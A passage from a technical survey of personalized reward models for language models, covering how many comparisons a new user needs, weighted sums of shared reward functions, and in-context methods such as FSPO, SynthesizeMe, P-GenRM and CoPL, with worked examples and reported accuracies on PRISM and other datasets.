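leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the error in the shared metric and prototypes, and the second is the error in the new user's weights. For seen users, the corresponding limit simplifies to √(K/m) once N is at least about d². The number of comparisons per person therefore grows with K, whereas Canal and colleagues' analysis has it growing with d.

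This result describes growth rates and doesn't give a usable number of comparisons. The constant in front of the second term is about 3 for a typical loss function, so with five prototypes, a new user would need 4,500 comparisons to bring this term below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number in practice may be far lower, because the theorem also covers unfavorable cases. The first term is no more useful for existing datasets, since d² is about 17 million with 4,096 dimensions and PRISM has 1,500 participants.

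The theorem also measures error relative to the best model with K prototypes. If a person's tastes lie outside the range the prototypes cover, even that model could predict them badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not generalize to such people.

### More people or more comparisons from each

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 comparisons to train the shared part of a model, either 50 from each of 20 people or one from each of 1,000. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that favors the second option.

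Their bound limits the gap between a model's average loss on the training comparisons and its average loss over the whole population. If the gap is large, a model can look good in training and still do badly for most people. Let N be the number of seen users (whom Barreto and colleagues call raters) and m the number of comparisons from each. W is the average variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, and B is the variance of the average loss between people. With probability at least 1 − δ,

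gap ≤ [g + √(g² + 18gN(W/m + B))] / (3N), where g = ln(2/δ)

More comparisons per person reduce W/m, because they measure the model's performance for each sampled person more precisely. They don't change B, because the sampled people may still differ from the population. With N fixed, the bound therefore approaches a constant above zero as m grows. As N grows, the bound falls toward zero at a rate of about 1/√N, even with one comparison per person.

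For example, suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 5%:

| People | Comparisons from each | Total | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.150 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.148 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

With 20 people, collecting 100 times as much data barely changes the bound. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 people reduces it by 87%. The first result is a concern for Reddit TLDR experiments, which typically train on 20 workers.

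The bound applies only to training the shared model, so a new user may still need to supply more than one comparison. After training fixes the features, the new user's K weights are still unknown, and only that user's comparisons can determine them. More seen users can help indirectly, by improving the features or showing which weights are common. In Chen and colleagues' formula, adding seen users shrinks the first term but doesn't change √(K/m).

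Even for training, one comparison per person is too few in practice. The bound shows how reliably the training loss reflects the true loss, not whether the model has learned how people differ. With one comparison from each person, we could learn that 60% prefer short answers and 60% prefer informal ones, but not whether these are the same people. A model must learn this overlap to infer one taste from another, which requires several comparisons from at least some people. Barreto and colleagues' result allows for this because it assumes people are drawn at random, so the same person can come up repeatedly.

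*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that comparisons without user identities can't reveal even the average score that a population gives a response. Pairing each comparison with a second one from the same user already allows a better approximation. According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* (2026), an MIT team proved that two-way comparisons alone contain no information about correlations, but that rankings of three alternatives from many people do contain it. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis also argue for going beyond two-way choices. PRISM has an advantage here because it includes ratings of up to four answers at once.

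Forced choices can also hide ties, because someone who likes two responses equally still has to pick one, and the choice looks like a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these ties from lasting differences between people, whatever the estimation method. Letting people answer "no preference" provides some of the missing information, which is a reason to keep the ties in Chatbot Arena votes.

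The seen users also have to differ in the ways that affect which responses people prefer. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning while it serves a fixed group of users. It measures the system's loss, meaning how much worse its chosen responses are than each user's favorites. If the users' weights vary in every direction that could change someone's favorite response, the total loss stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, the total loss keeps growing for every learning method in a broad class. The proof assumes that each user's favorite is clearly better than the runner-up, but the need for varied users probably applies more widely. For example, a thousand people who all feel the same way about humor provide little evidence about how to treat someone who feels differently.

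### Assumptions that fail in practice

These estimates assume that the model has the right form, that errors are independent, and that the features capture what people care about. All three assumptions are doubtful for chatbot users.

Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixed population generally doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if every individual does. Suppose half of all users score A two points above B and B two points above C, while the other half are indifferent. Then 69% of all users choose A over B, and 69% choose B over C. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two results predicts that 83% will choose A over C, but only 74% do. A personalized model avoids this problem only if each person's tastes are stable. Someone who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home is also a mixture, which one set of weights can't describe.

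Errors are often not independent either, so asking someone the same question several times and taking the majority answer may not correct them. Jamieson and Nowak point out that a single person may repeat the same mistake every time. Their second algorithm, designed for this case, gathers evidence about a pair by comparing both responses with others that may rank between them. It needs on the order of d log² n comparisons, multiplied by 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the error rate. That factor is about 3 when the error rate is 20% and 11 when it is 35%. The algorithm guarantees only an approximately correct ranking.

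More comparisons can't make up for a missing feature. If a person cares whether an answer is funny but none of the K features reflects humor, the model can only attribute choices based on humor to other features or to noise.

Jamieson and Nowak's experiment with human ratings of the similarity between 100 audio signals gives some idea of the combined effect. They used each signal in turn as the ideal point for ranking the others. In two dimensions, a ranking needs at least about 24 comparisons if every answer is error-free. Their error-tolerant algorithm used about 700 per ranking and still ordered 31% of pairs differently from the human ratings. A two-dimensional map based on all the ratings ordered 23% of pairs differently, so most of the error came from the map and from inconsistencies in the ratings, and more comparisons would not have removed it.

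## Fitting a few personal weights to shared reward functions

Twenty comparisons from one person can't determine the thousands of weights in a full reward model. Most personalized reward models therefore use a weighted sum of K shared features, or reward functions. Comparisons from many seen users determine the functions, and a new user's comparisons only have to determine the weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_{u,1} φ_1(x, y) + … + w_{u,K} φ_K(x, y)

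Here φ_k(x, y) is the k-th function's score for response y to prompt x, and w_{u,k} is person u's weight on it.

### Training on many people, then fitting one

Training learns the shared functions and every seen user's weights together. It starts with provisional values for both, then adjusts them to lower the usual penalty on everyone's comparisons. Each comparison changes the shared functions and the weights of the person who made it, but not anyone else's weights.

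In LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, each shared reward function is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model produces for a response. With five functions and 1,000 seen users, training fits 20,480 weights for the functions and 5,000 personal weights. Fitting a separate function for each user would require about 4.1 million weights in total.

When a new user arrives, the functions stay frozen and only the K weights change. Because the scores φ_k are already known, finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the support set. Unlike the joint training of functions and weights, this regression has no local optima that are worse than the best solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that solving it takes about a tenth of a second per user.

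The training data has to identify who made each choice. If half of all users like long answers and half like short ones, their preferences cancel out in the pooled data, so representing length doesn't help a population model predict choices. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable traits, such as length and the number of adverbs. They trained 32 shared reward functions using user identities, then gave the model ten comparisons from each of 500 new users. The model predicted about 70% of their choices correctly. Refitting the last layer of a population model to each user's ten comparisons did not improve its predictions.

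Barreto and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned without data on who made each comparison miss the differences between people. But the last layer of a language model this size has about 2,000 weights, far more than ten comparisons can determine, so refitting it for each person could have failed even if the pooled features captured those differences. More complex networks with personal parameters also did poorly with ten comparisons.

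### A worked example with five comparisons

Suppose there are two shared functions, thoroughness and informality, and the average person's weights are 1 and 0. The average person likes thorough answers and is indifferent to tone. A new user makes five choices. To fit the weights w, we minimize

Σ −log σ(w · d_i) + (λ/2) ‖w − w̄‖²

where d_i lists the chosen response's scores minus the rejected response's scores, and w̄ is the average person's weights. The first part is the usual penalty for poor predictions. The second part, called regularization, is a penalty for departing from the average person, and λ sets its strength. At the minimum, the weights satisfy

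w = w̄ + (1/λ) Σ (1 − p_i) d_i

where p_i is the probability that the fitted weights give to the choice the person actually made. Choices that the weights already predict well barely move them, while surprising choices move them a lot. With λ = 1, the weights develop as follows:

| Comparison | Thoroughness, chosen minus rejected | Informality, chosen minus rejected | Fitted weights (thoroughness, informality) |
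|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 1.20, 0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | 0.84, 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 0.87, 0.95 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.41, 0.90 |
| 5 | +1 | +2 | 0.47, 0.99 |

In the second comparison, the user picks a much more informal but somewhat less thorough answer. An average person would do this only 27% of the time, so the weight on informality rises sharply. In the fourth, the user picks the less thorough of two equally informal answers. This could be a slip or a real dislike of thorough answers. The fitted weight on thoroughness falls by half but stays positive, because most people like thoroughness and one choice is weak evidence that this user doesn't. Two more choices like the fourth would make the weight negative.

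Without regularization, fitting the same five comparisons makes the weights grow without limit. The weights −1 and 2 predict all five choices correctly, but −10 and 20 predict them with higher probability and so get a lower penalty. The result is a near-certain prediction that this user dislikes thorough answers, based only on the fourth choice.

The values the weights are pulled towards also matter. A common form of regularization penalizes the size of the weights, which pulls them towards zero instead of towards the average person's weights. With the same strength, it gives −0.14 and 1.02. The weights no longer grow without limit, but the weight on thoroughness still has the wrong sign for most people who would make these five choices. A new user's weights also start at zero, so before the first comparison the model predicts that the user is equally likely to prefer either option.

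The right value of λ depends on how much people's weights differ. If personal weights follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 1, λ should be 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, λ should be 4, and the five comparisons then give weights of 0.80 and 0.46. Developers can estimate the standard deviation from the seen users.

### Four versions of the model

The main versions of the weighted sum differ in how they build the shared functions and in what limits a new user's weights.

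| Method | Shared functions | Personal weights | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | K outputs of a language model | Positive or negative | Mainly the number of functions |
| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Weighted sums of 4,096 fixed numbers | Zero or positive, adding up to one | The restriction on the weights |
| PReF (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*) | K outputs of a language model | Positive or negative | A pull towards zero |
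| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | Closeness to K prototypes | Zero or positive, adding up to one | The restriction on the weights |

PAL looks different at first because its weights combine prototypes p_1, …, p_K into an ideal point. In one of its two forms, a network f places responses and prototypes in the same space. If f is linear, the difference between two responses' scores is the same as it would be with the score

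r_u(y) = −Σ w_{u,k} ‖f(y) − f(p_k)‖²

Each prototype therefore acts as a shared function that rewards closeness to it. In PAL's other form, the prototypes also depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this form is a special case of the weighted sum.

Requiring the weights to be positive and add up to one keeps them from growing without limit, but it can also stop the model from describing some people's preferences. If weights can be negative, one function is enough to describe someone who always prefers the opposite of the majority, because that person gets a negative weight. LoRe and PAL can describe this person only if one of their K functions is reversed, which requires enough seen users with reversed tastes.

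PReF's pull towards zero also sets the scale of the functions and weights during training. Comparisons alone can't determine that scale, because doubling a function and halving everyone's weight on it leaves all predictions unchanged. More generally, many different sets of functions give the same predictions, and a function need not correspond to a trait that people would recognize. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, GPT-4 described how the highest-scoring responses on each function differed from the lowest-scoring ones. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled traits that the researchers had given their simulated users.

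Joint training can also end in a poor solution if it starts from a bad initial guess. PReF arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then uses singular value decomposition to find the K patterns that best summarize the table and starts training from them. Random starts made the results vary much more from run to run, especially for new users. But this method requires several people to judge the same pairs. PRISM participants each judged answers to their own prompts, so the PReF experiments filled in the table with simulated choices.

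It isn't clear that any of these four versions beats a population model on real people's choices in PRISM. Bose and colleagues report 71% accuracy for new users with LoRe, against 61% for a population model. When Cai and colleagues ran both, they got 63% for LoRe and 64% for the population model, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* reports about 60% for each. The reruns come from researchers with competing methods, who had less reason to tune LoRe carefully. But the original ten-point gain is hard to explain. If everyone had the same weights, LoRe would reduce to a single weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, which is what the population model is. The gain would have to come from fitting personal weights to about four comparisons per person, or from a poorly fitted population model.

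LoRe's success on PersonalLLM is also inconclusive, because the simulated users' preferences there are built from weighted sums of reward functions, the same structure LoRe assumes.

### Where a new user should start

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* criticizes LoRe and PReF for estimating each new user's weights without using what the seen users have in common. This can make predictions for new users less accurate. In the paper's reruns on the most varied PersonalLLM users, PReF predicted 94% of choices correctly for seen users but only 81% for new ones, while a population model reached about 90% for both. The pull towards zero is a likely cause of the drop. PReF may also have done worse because it normally chooses its own questions, but in this test it had to use the comparisons it was given.

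Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the seen users' weights as a starting point for new users of PAL. This works well if most people are close to the average. But if half the population has a weight of +1 on informality and the other half −1, the average is zero. Pulling new users' estimates towards zero makes them all look more indifferent to informality than they are.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses the records of earlier users to build a prior, a description of which weights are plausible before a new user has made any choices. The prior is made of several bell curves, each centered on a different kind of user. The new user's first choices make one of the curves more probable, and later choices adjust the weights within it.

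Puech and colleagues tested their system on a simulated tutoring service, where a language model played students who each asked 24 questions. For every question, the system chose two of six teaching styles and the student picked the better answer. The researchers measured the gap in quality between the two answers shown and the student's favorites. The system started with no data on any student. Counting from each student's first question, it closed 44% to 48% of the gap that could be closed, compared with showing two styles at random.

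Weights chosen in hindsight for each student would have closed a little over 80% of the gap. The limits of a weighted sum therefore account for less than a fifth of it, and most of the system's shortfall came from having to learn each student's weights during the session. All the students were simulated, so these proportions may not hold for people.

### Learning a starting point by practicing

In January 2026, Cai and colleagues proposed meta reward modeling, which uses the same weighted sum but changes the goal of training. It trains the functions and starting weights to predict the seen users' choices well after a small adjustment to each person, rather than without one, because a new user will also need that adjustment.

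Training simulates the arrival of a new user over and over, using seen users whose later choices are known. For each seen user, it sets aside 10% of the person's training comparisons for the adjustment and keeps 90% to check the result. The inner step starts from the shared weights w₀ and moves them once in the direction that most reduces the penalty on the 10%:

w_u = w₀ + α Σ (1 − p_i) d_i

The step size is α, and p_i is now the probability that the starting weights give to the person's choice. In the example with five comparisons, a step size of 0.1 would move the weights from (1, 0) to (0.91, 0.28). The method has no explicit penalty for departing from the average, but taking only one step has a similar effect because it limits how far the weights can move.

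The outer step computes the penalty of the adjusted weights on the other 90%, then changes w₀ and the shared functions to reduce it. This calculation accounts for how the inner step changes w₀, so it favors starting weights that predict well after one step. These may differ from the weights that predict best without adjustment. The approach follows a general technique that Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017 for learning new tasks from a few examples.

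The outer step also gives more influence to people whose choices are hard to predict. If L_u is user u's penalty after the adjustment, the method multiplies it by

σ((L_u − τ) / γ)

where τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the emphasis changes around it. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and put the threshold in the middle of the group of users being processed. A user at the threshold gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose penalty is 0.5 higher gets 0.73. In their main experiments they processed only two users at a time, so the emphasis was mild. If the two penalties are 0.6 and 0.8 and the threshold lies halfway between them, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55.

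Putting more emphasis on the hardest users didn't help. When Cai and colleagues set the threshold so that only the hardest 10% of users were above it, overall accuracy fell and accuracy for the worst-predicted users didn't improve. Very small values of γ, which put nearly all the weight on the hardest users, also lowered accuracy.

To find out which parts of the method matter, they removed one at a time and measured accuracy on PRISM:

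| Version | Seen users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Without the emphasis on hard-to-predict users | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| One adaptable network instead of a weighted sum | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Weights fitted separately, without a learned starting point | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Population model, for comparison | 64.3% | 64.2% |

These are averages over 20 random divisions of the participants, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9 points. The learned starting point makes the largest difference, 1.7 points. It moves the personalized model from about a point worse than the population model to 0.5–0.7 points better. On PRISM, a good starting point mainly prevents the harm from fitting weights to a few comparisons.

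The table doesn't include a version with the learned starting point but no personal adjustment, so it doesn't show how much a person's own comparisons contribute. They may contribute very little. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues used a single inner step with a learning rate of 0.001. They report using Adam, whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the person chose. In the example, the weights would move from (1, 0) to about (0.999, 0.001). A change this small matters only if the functions produce very large scores or the starting weights are very small. Training could lead to either, but much of the half-point gain could also come from better shared functions.

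### How many functions to use

Cai and colleagues found a slight improvement from using two functions instead of one, and no noticeable gain from using more. With one function, a personal weight can only scale the scores or reverse them, so everyone with a positive weight gets the same predictions. Going from almost no personalization to some therefore helped only slightly on PRISM.

Even with two shared reward functions, a model can't represent much variety between people. Doubling both of a person's weights makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change which response the model predicts they will prefer. Only the ratio between the weights matters for accuracy, so if both weights are positive, the model places everyone on a single scale between the two functions.

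A model can be much less accurate if the shared functions leave out one of a person's tastes. Suppose the shared functions account for half the variance in the score differences that drive a person's choices, humor accounts for the other half, and the two parts are independent and normally distributed. Even with perfect weights and a person who never makes a mistake, the model would predict only 75% of choices correctly. If the functions accounted for 80% of the variance, it would predict 85% correctly.

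Adding functions raises this limit but makes it easier to fit noise. Suppose a person answers at random, by flipping a coin. A counting rule that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the probability that some set of weights nevertheless predicts every answer correctly:

| Comparisons | 2 functions | 6 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 75% | 100% |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 3% | 100% |
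| 40 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 50% |

With six reward functions and ten comparisons, a perfect fit is almost no evidence that the model has found the person's real preferences. Theoretical estimates support this, since the number of comparisons needed to break even grows in proportion to the number of weights.

These calculations assume that the weights can take any value. Pulling each person's weights towards the average makes adding functions much less risky. If seen users hardly differ in how they weigh a function, a new user's weight on it should stay near the average until there is strong evidence that it differs. This may be why Cai and colleagues saw no harm from larger values of K, since a single small step from a shared starting point lets the extra weights fit little noise.

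The best number of reward functions, K, also depends on how varied the users are. Bose and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 and kept the one that predicted best on held-out data. In the simulated version of PRISM used for PReF, where new users made 40 choices each, using more than six functions helped little. The patterns in the table of choices also became much weaker after about the sixth, which suggests a way to choose K before fitting anyone's weights. Barreto and colleagues simulated users with 13 independent tastes and found that 32 functions kept accuracy nearly constant however much the users disagreed.

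Models of real people's choices have so far needed fewer reward functions. Chen and colleagues matched or beat earlier models on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images, with a single function (K = 1) and therefore no personalization. They suspect that strict instructions made the people in such datasets judge alike. If so, a small K may be enough for the existing data but too small for chatbot users who follow their own tastes.

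### A separate model for each person

A developer could instead train a complete reward model for each person, using only that person's comparisons. This model isn't limited to the tastes of the users whose comparisons trained the shared functions, but it has to learn everything people have in common, such as a preference for answers that address the question, from one person's data. In the PReF experiments with simulated users, separate models needed about 25 times as many comparisons as the weighted sum to reach the same performance.

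The weighted sum can turn into separate models if K is too large. With as many functions as seen users, training could give each person their own function and a weight of zero on all the others. The functions would fit the seen users well but might not help with a new one. Barreto and colleagues warn about this and recommend limiting the number of functions or regularizing them.

Separate models are most useful for people with unusual tastes and a lot of data, like the simulated user in Dong and colleagues' experiment who usually disagreed with the majority. For someone who usually disagrees with the majority but has made only tens of comparisons, a developer could instead give the population model's score a negative weight, which requires learning only one number.

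## Inferring a person's tastes from examples without fitting new parameters

A developer who uses a weighted sum has to fit weights for every new user. The alternative is a network that takes the new user's comparisons as input, along with a prompt and two responses, and predicts which response the user will prefer. The network is trained beforehand on other people's comparisons, and its parameters stay fixed when a new user arrives. What it can infer from five choices therefore depends on what it learned in training about which tastes go together.

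### An encoder for a hidden variable

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version of this idea, VPL, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They assume that each person's choices depend on a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers. An encoder network takes a person's comparisons and outputs a distribution over the values of z that fit them. A reward model then scores a response given a value of z.

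Training adjusts both networks together to reduce

−log P(choices | z) + KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

averaged over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The first term is the familiar penalty for poor predictions. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from a prior p(z) that is the same for everyone.

Suppose z is a single number and the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.09. A much more definite estimate, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.4, adds 1.62. If the definite estimate raises the probability of each choice from 50% to 80%, it lowers the first term by 0.47 per comparison, so it reduces the total loss only for someone who has made at least four comparisons. The prior therefore has the same effect as pulling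 a new user's weights towards the average.

The width of the encoder's distribution also indicates how uncertain the model still is about a user, which helps in choosing what to ask next.

VPL can fail by ignoring z. The encoder then returns the prior for everyone, the second term drops to zero, and the result is a population model. Something close to this happened in *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which trained VPL on 10,000 simulated users with eight comparisons each. Half put helpfulness first and half put honesty first. On pairs where the two groups disagreed, VPL was right 50.3% of the time and a population model 49.9%. Poddar and colleagues had reported gains of 10% to 25% over earlier methods, also with simulated users, but they inferred each user's tastes from a small fixed pool of pairs. *CoPL* drew on about 26,000 pairs, which makes it much harder to recognize a type of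 user from eight answers.

### Practicing on other people's examples

A network can also predict preferences directly from examples, without a separate hidden variable. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, to do this for groups of people. Each training step picks a group at random and splits its preference data into context points, whose answers the transformer receives, and target points, whose answers it must predict. The step then adjusts the transformer's parameters to reduce its errors on the target points.

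The number of examples varies between training steps, so the same transformer learns to work with few or many. By design, reordering the examples doesn't change its prediction. In the version that Dong and colleagues tested, a language model first converts each example into a list of numbers, so a long response takes up no more of the transformer's input than a short one.

The approach, usually called GPO, resembles the meta reward modeling of Cai and colleagues, which also learns how to adapt by training on seen users. Their method adapts to a person by updating the weights by one step, while GPO's transformer can learn its own rule for combining the person's examples.

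Dong and colleagues found that with 30 to 300 comparisons from a new simulated PersonalLLM user, GPO performed nearly as well as separate models trained on a user's full data. On P-SOUPS, however, GPO failed to learn personal preferences, and more training data didn't help. They attribute this failure to the extreme disagreement between the P-SOUPS personas. Another possible reason is that there are only six personas, which gives the transformer few examples of how people vary.

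In tests by Ryan and colleagues on real people's choices in PRISM, GPO correctly predicted 55% to 56% of choices, while a fine-tuned population model correctly predicted 62% to 64%. The two differ in more than personalization, because training the population model adjusted the language model itself on all the unfiltered training data, which GPO's training did not.

### Training a language model on invented people

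FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) puts the comparisons into a language model's prompt as text. Language models can use examples in a prompt to some extent, but small ones do it badly. When Dong and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, the three past comparisons most similar to the current question, its predictions were close to chance on all three of their datasets.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, therefore trained a model specifically to use such examples. Each training step picks a user, places four or eight of that user's comparisons in the prompt, and adds a new question with two responses. Training then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other one. The score of a response y is

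r(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where x is the whole prompt, including the comparisons, π is the probability from the trained model, π_ref is the probability from the model before this training, and β is a constant. The same model can predict a user's choice or write a personalized answer.

This training needs comparisons from many different people. Singh and colleagues had language models generate more than a million of them. For everyday questions, such as what to do at the weekend, they created 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age group, gender and region. Responses sampled in the ordinary way were too alike, so they had a model list different viewpoints on each question (visit a museum, go hiking, have a ten-course dinner) and write a response for each.

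A short persona doesn't determine whether someone prefers a museum to a hike. In such cases, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a sentence to the persona explaining the choice. This made the simulated users much more consistent. Before the additions, their choices were about as unpredictable as flips of a coin that lands on one side 66% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was about 97%.

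Singh and colleagues tested the model on 50 real people, who each made nine choices and then compared answers to 11 further questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answer over the original model's 68% of the time, and over the answer from a model trained to imitate the synthetic responses 72% of the time.

It isn't clear how much of this preference is due to personalization. In tests with simulated users, a model trained on pooled preferences beat the original model 72% of the time, and FSPO beat it 83% of the time, so about two-thirds of FSPO's advantage required no personal information. The human study didn't include that pooled model or a version of FSPO with somebody else's choices in the prompt.

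Singh and colleagues report that FSPO reaches 82.8% accuracy for new users on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a population model. Most other personalized models reach about 65% or less on this dataset. FSPO's accuracy may be higher because the examples in the prompt include the same answers as the test pairs. Suppose a participant rated four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and five of the six resulting pairs are in the prompt. If the missing pair is A and C, the model can infer that A wins because A beat B and B beat C. Three of the six pairs can be inferred this way. A model that got those right and predicted 62% of the others correctly would score 81%. Singh and colleagues don't describe how they separated examples from test pairs, so this is only a guess.

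Prompt length limits how many comparisons FSPO can use. Responses in the human study averaged about 250 words, so 300 comparisons of two responses each would take at least 150,000 words. That is more than the model's nominal limit of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Singh and colleagues had the resources to train on only part of that length. They shortened many training responses to fit. Newer models accept a million tokens or more, but processing that many for every prediction takes a lot of computation.

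### Writing a description of the person

A short description of a person's tastes takes up much less room than the comparisons it summarizes. It can also be stored, moved to a different model, and checked by that person. Singh and colleagues trained FSPO to write such a description before answering, rewarding descriptions that resembled the simulated user's true persona.

SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, has real people as users, so it has no true persona to learn from. It first asks a language model to predict each of a person's choices and explain the prediction, without any information about the person. It discards the explanations for wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the person's other choices. The language model then writes a persona from these explanations. Ten more trials,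 with the persona in the prompt, select the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

These checks are weak when a person has made only 5 to 15 comparisons. A wrong explanation still goes with a correct prediction about half the time, because there are only two responses to choose from. Picking the best of ten sets doesn't help much. If all ten sets predicted four validation choices at random, there would be a 98% chance that at least one got three or more right.

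With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the main experiments, the persona did not improve predictions, but the examples did:

| Information about the user in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Past comparisons | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Both | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about 4 points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. Personas did somewhat better with a smaller model. Even the best of these results are well below those of the fine-tuned population model, which reached 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM.

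Many of the personas may be too general to distinguish one person from another. PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether each persona matched its owner's statement. Of the personas written by the 70B model, 56% matched strongly, but 46% to 47% still matched when paired with randomly chosen participants. Of the personas for the 131 Arena users, 93 fell into a group for people who value analytical depth, and only 8 into one for people who value humor.

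On simulated users, in contrast, descriptions raised FSPO's win rate over the original model from 83% to 90%, about the same rate as the original model reached with the true persona in its prompt. But unlike real people's choices, these users' choices were generated from written personas, so a written persona is an ideal summary of them.

### Descriptions that change with the question

Someone may want a short answer while driving and a long one in the evening, so a fixed persona can't capture their preferences. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write a new analysis for each question. The model takes the question, the two responses and three of the user's earlier comparisons, then writes a persona for the situation, a list of weighted criteria, and a score for each response.

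The model first learns to imitate analyses by OpenAI's o3 that led to correct predictions. It then trains with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Each output receives up to 1 point for a correct prediction and up to 0.5 for covering preferences the user stated or another model inferred. The last stage adds increasingly difficult cases.

In one example, the model's analysis of a request for music gives helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100, factual accuracy 20 and creativity 10. For the same person's question about moral responsibility, it drops creativity and gives philosophical engagement 15. Three comparisons provide at most three bits of information, far too little to support this much detail. The model also had the person's stated wishes and ratings of individual qualities, but without such information most of the weights would have to come from its general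 assumptions about people.

FSPO's descriptions have the same problem. Singh and colleagues show one for a simulated 53-year-old travel blogger whose true persona lists more than a dozen tastes, including van life, dark humor and long-term financial security. FSPO instead described a nature lover who cares more about human connection than material wealth. The true persona includes nothing about nature, and the taste for financial security suggests that the blogger does care about money. When the user asked about volunteering, the model suggested community gardens, conservation work and environmental education. Singh and colleagues consider the description a good qualitative match, and parts of it do match, such as the interest in new experiences. But a reader can't tell which parts the comparisons support.

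P-GenRM reduces this risk by writing several analyses of the same user and averaging the scores. If the assumption that the user loves nature appears in only one of eight analyses, it has little effect on the average score. Zhang and colleagues chose three comparisons because a fourth did not improve accuracy.

### Borrowing from similar people

A few comparisons may be enough to find earlier users with similar tastes, even if they are too few to describe those tastes. Collaborative filtering uses this idea to predict a person's preferences from those of people who made similar choices.

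CoPL builds a network that links each user to the responses they chose (positive links) and rejected (negative links). Each user and response has an embedding, a list of numbers that CoPL repeatedly updates using the embeddings of that user's or response's neighbors in the network. Two users who never judged the same pair of responses can therefore end up with similar embeddings if a chain of other users and responses connects them. CoPL then trains a language model to score responses using the user's embedding.

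For a new user, it finds seen users who chose at least one of the same responses and averages their embeddings. The weight of each seen user u is proportional to

exp(γ_u / κ), where γ_u = Σ log σ(s_u(A) − s_u(B))

The sum runs over the new user's comparisons, A is the response the new user chose, and s_u is the predicted score for user u. With κ = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability that user u would have made all the new user's choices. For example, if one seen user would have made each of three choices with probability 80% and another with probability 40%, their weights have a ratio of 0.512 to 0.064, or 8 to 1. A smaller κ shifts more weight to the best match.

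Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on four groups of simulated users, with 16 comparisons from each new user. CoPL was 61.6% accurate, compared with 55.7% for a population model and 61.3% for separate models of the four groups. Replacing the weighted average with an unweighted one lowered CoPL's accuracy to 59.9%, and fitting a new embedding to the 16 comparisons gave 59.2%.

These conditions are unusually favorable. The 10,000 seen users fall into four groups, so about 2,500 of them have exactly the same tastes as any new user. They also judge pairs from a shared set, so about six seen users have judged each pair. In PRISM, prompts differ from person to person, so a new user would usually have no response in common with anyone, and CoPL could then find no neighbors.

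A cruder method copies the reward model of the most similar user already seen. Dong and colleagues tried this for new simulated users in PersonalLLM and found it only slightly better than the population model. The most similar person in a small group can still have quite different tastes, and copying a single model also copies its errors, which averaging several models would reduce.

P-GenRM provides evidence from real people. It sorts users into 50 clusters, which Zhang and colleagues call prototypes, based on embeddings of their written preference analyses. For a new user, it finds the nearest cluster and the most similar users within it, then scores the responses again using those users' preferences. The final score adds the average of the user's own scores to the average of the similar users' scores, so the two averages count equally. These are the results with an 8-billion-parameter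 model:

| Scores that the model combines | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user's own comparisons | 72.7% | 65.3% |
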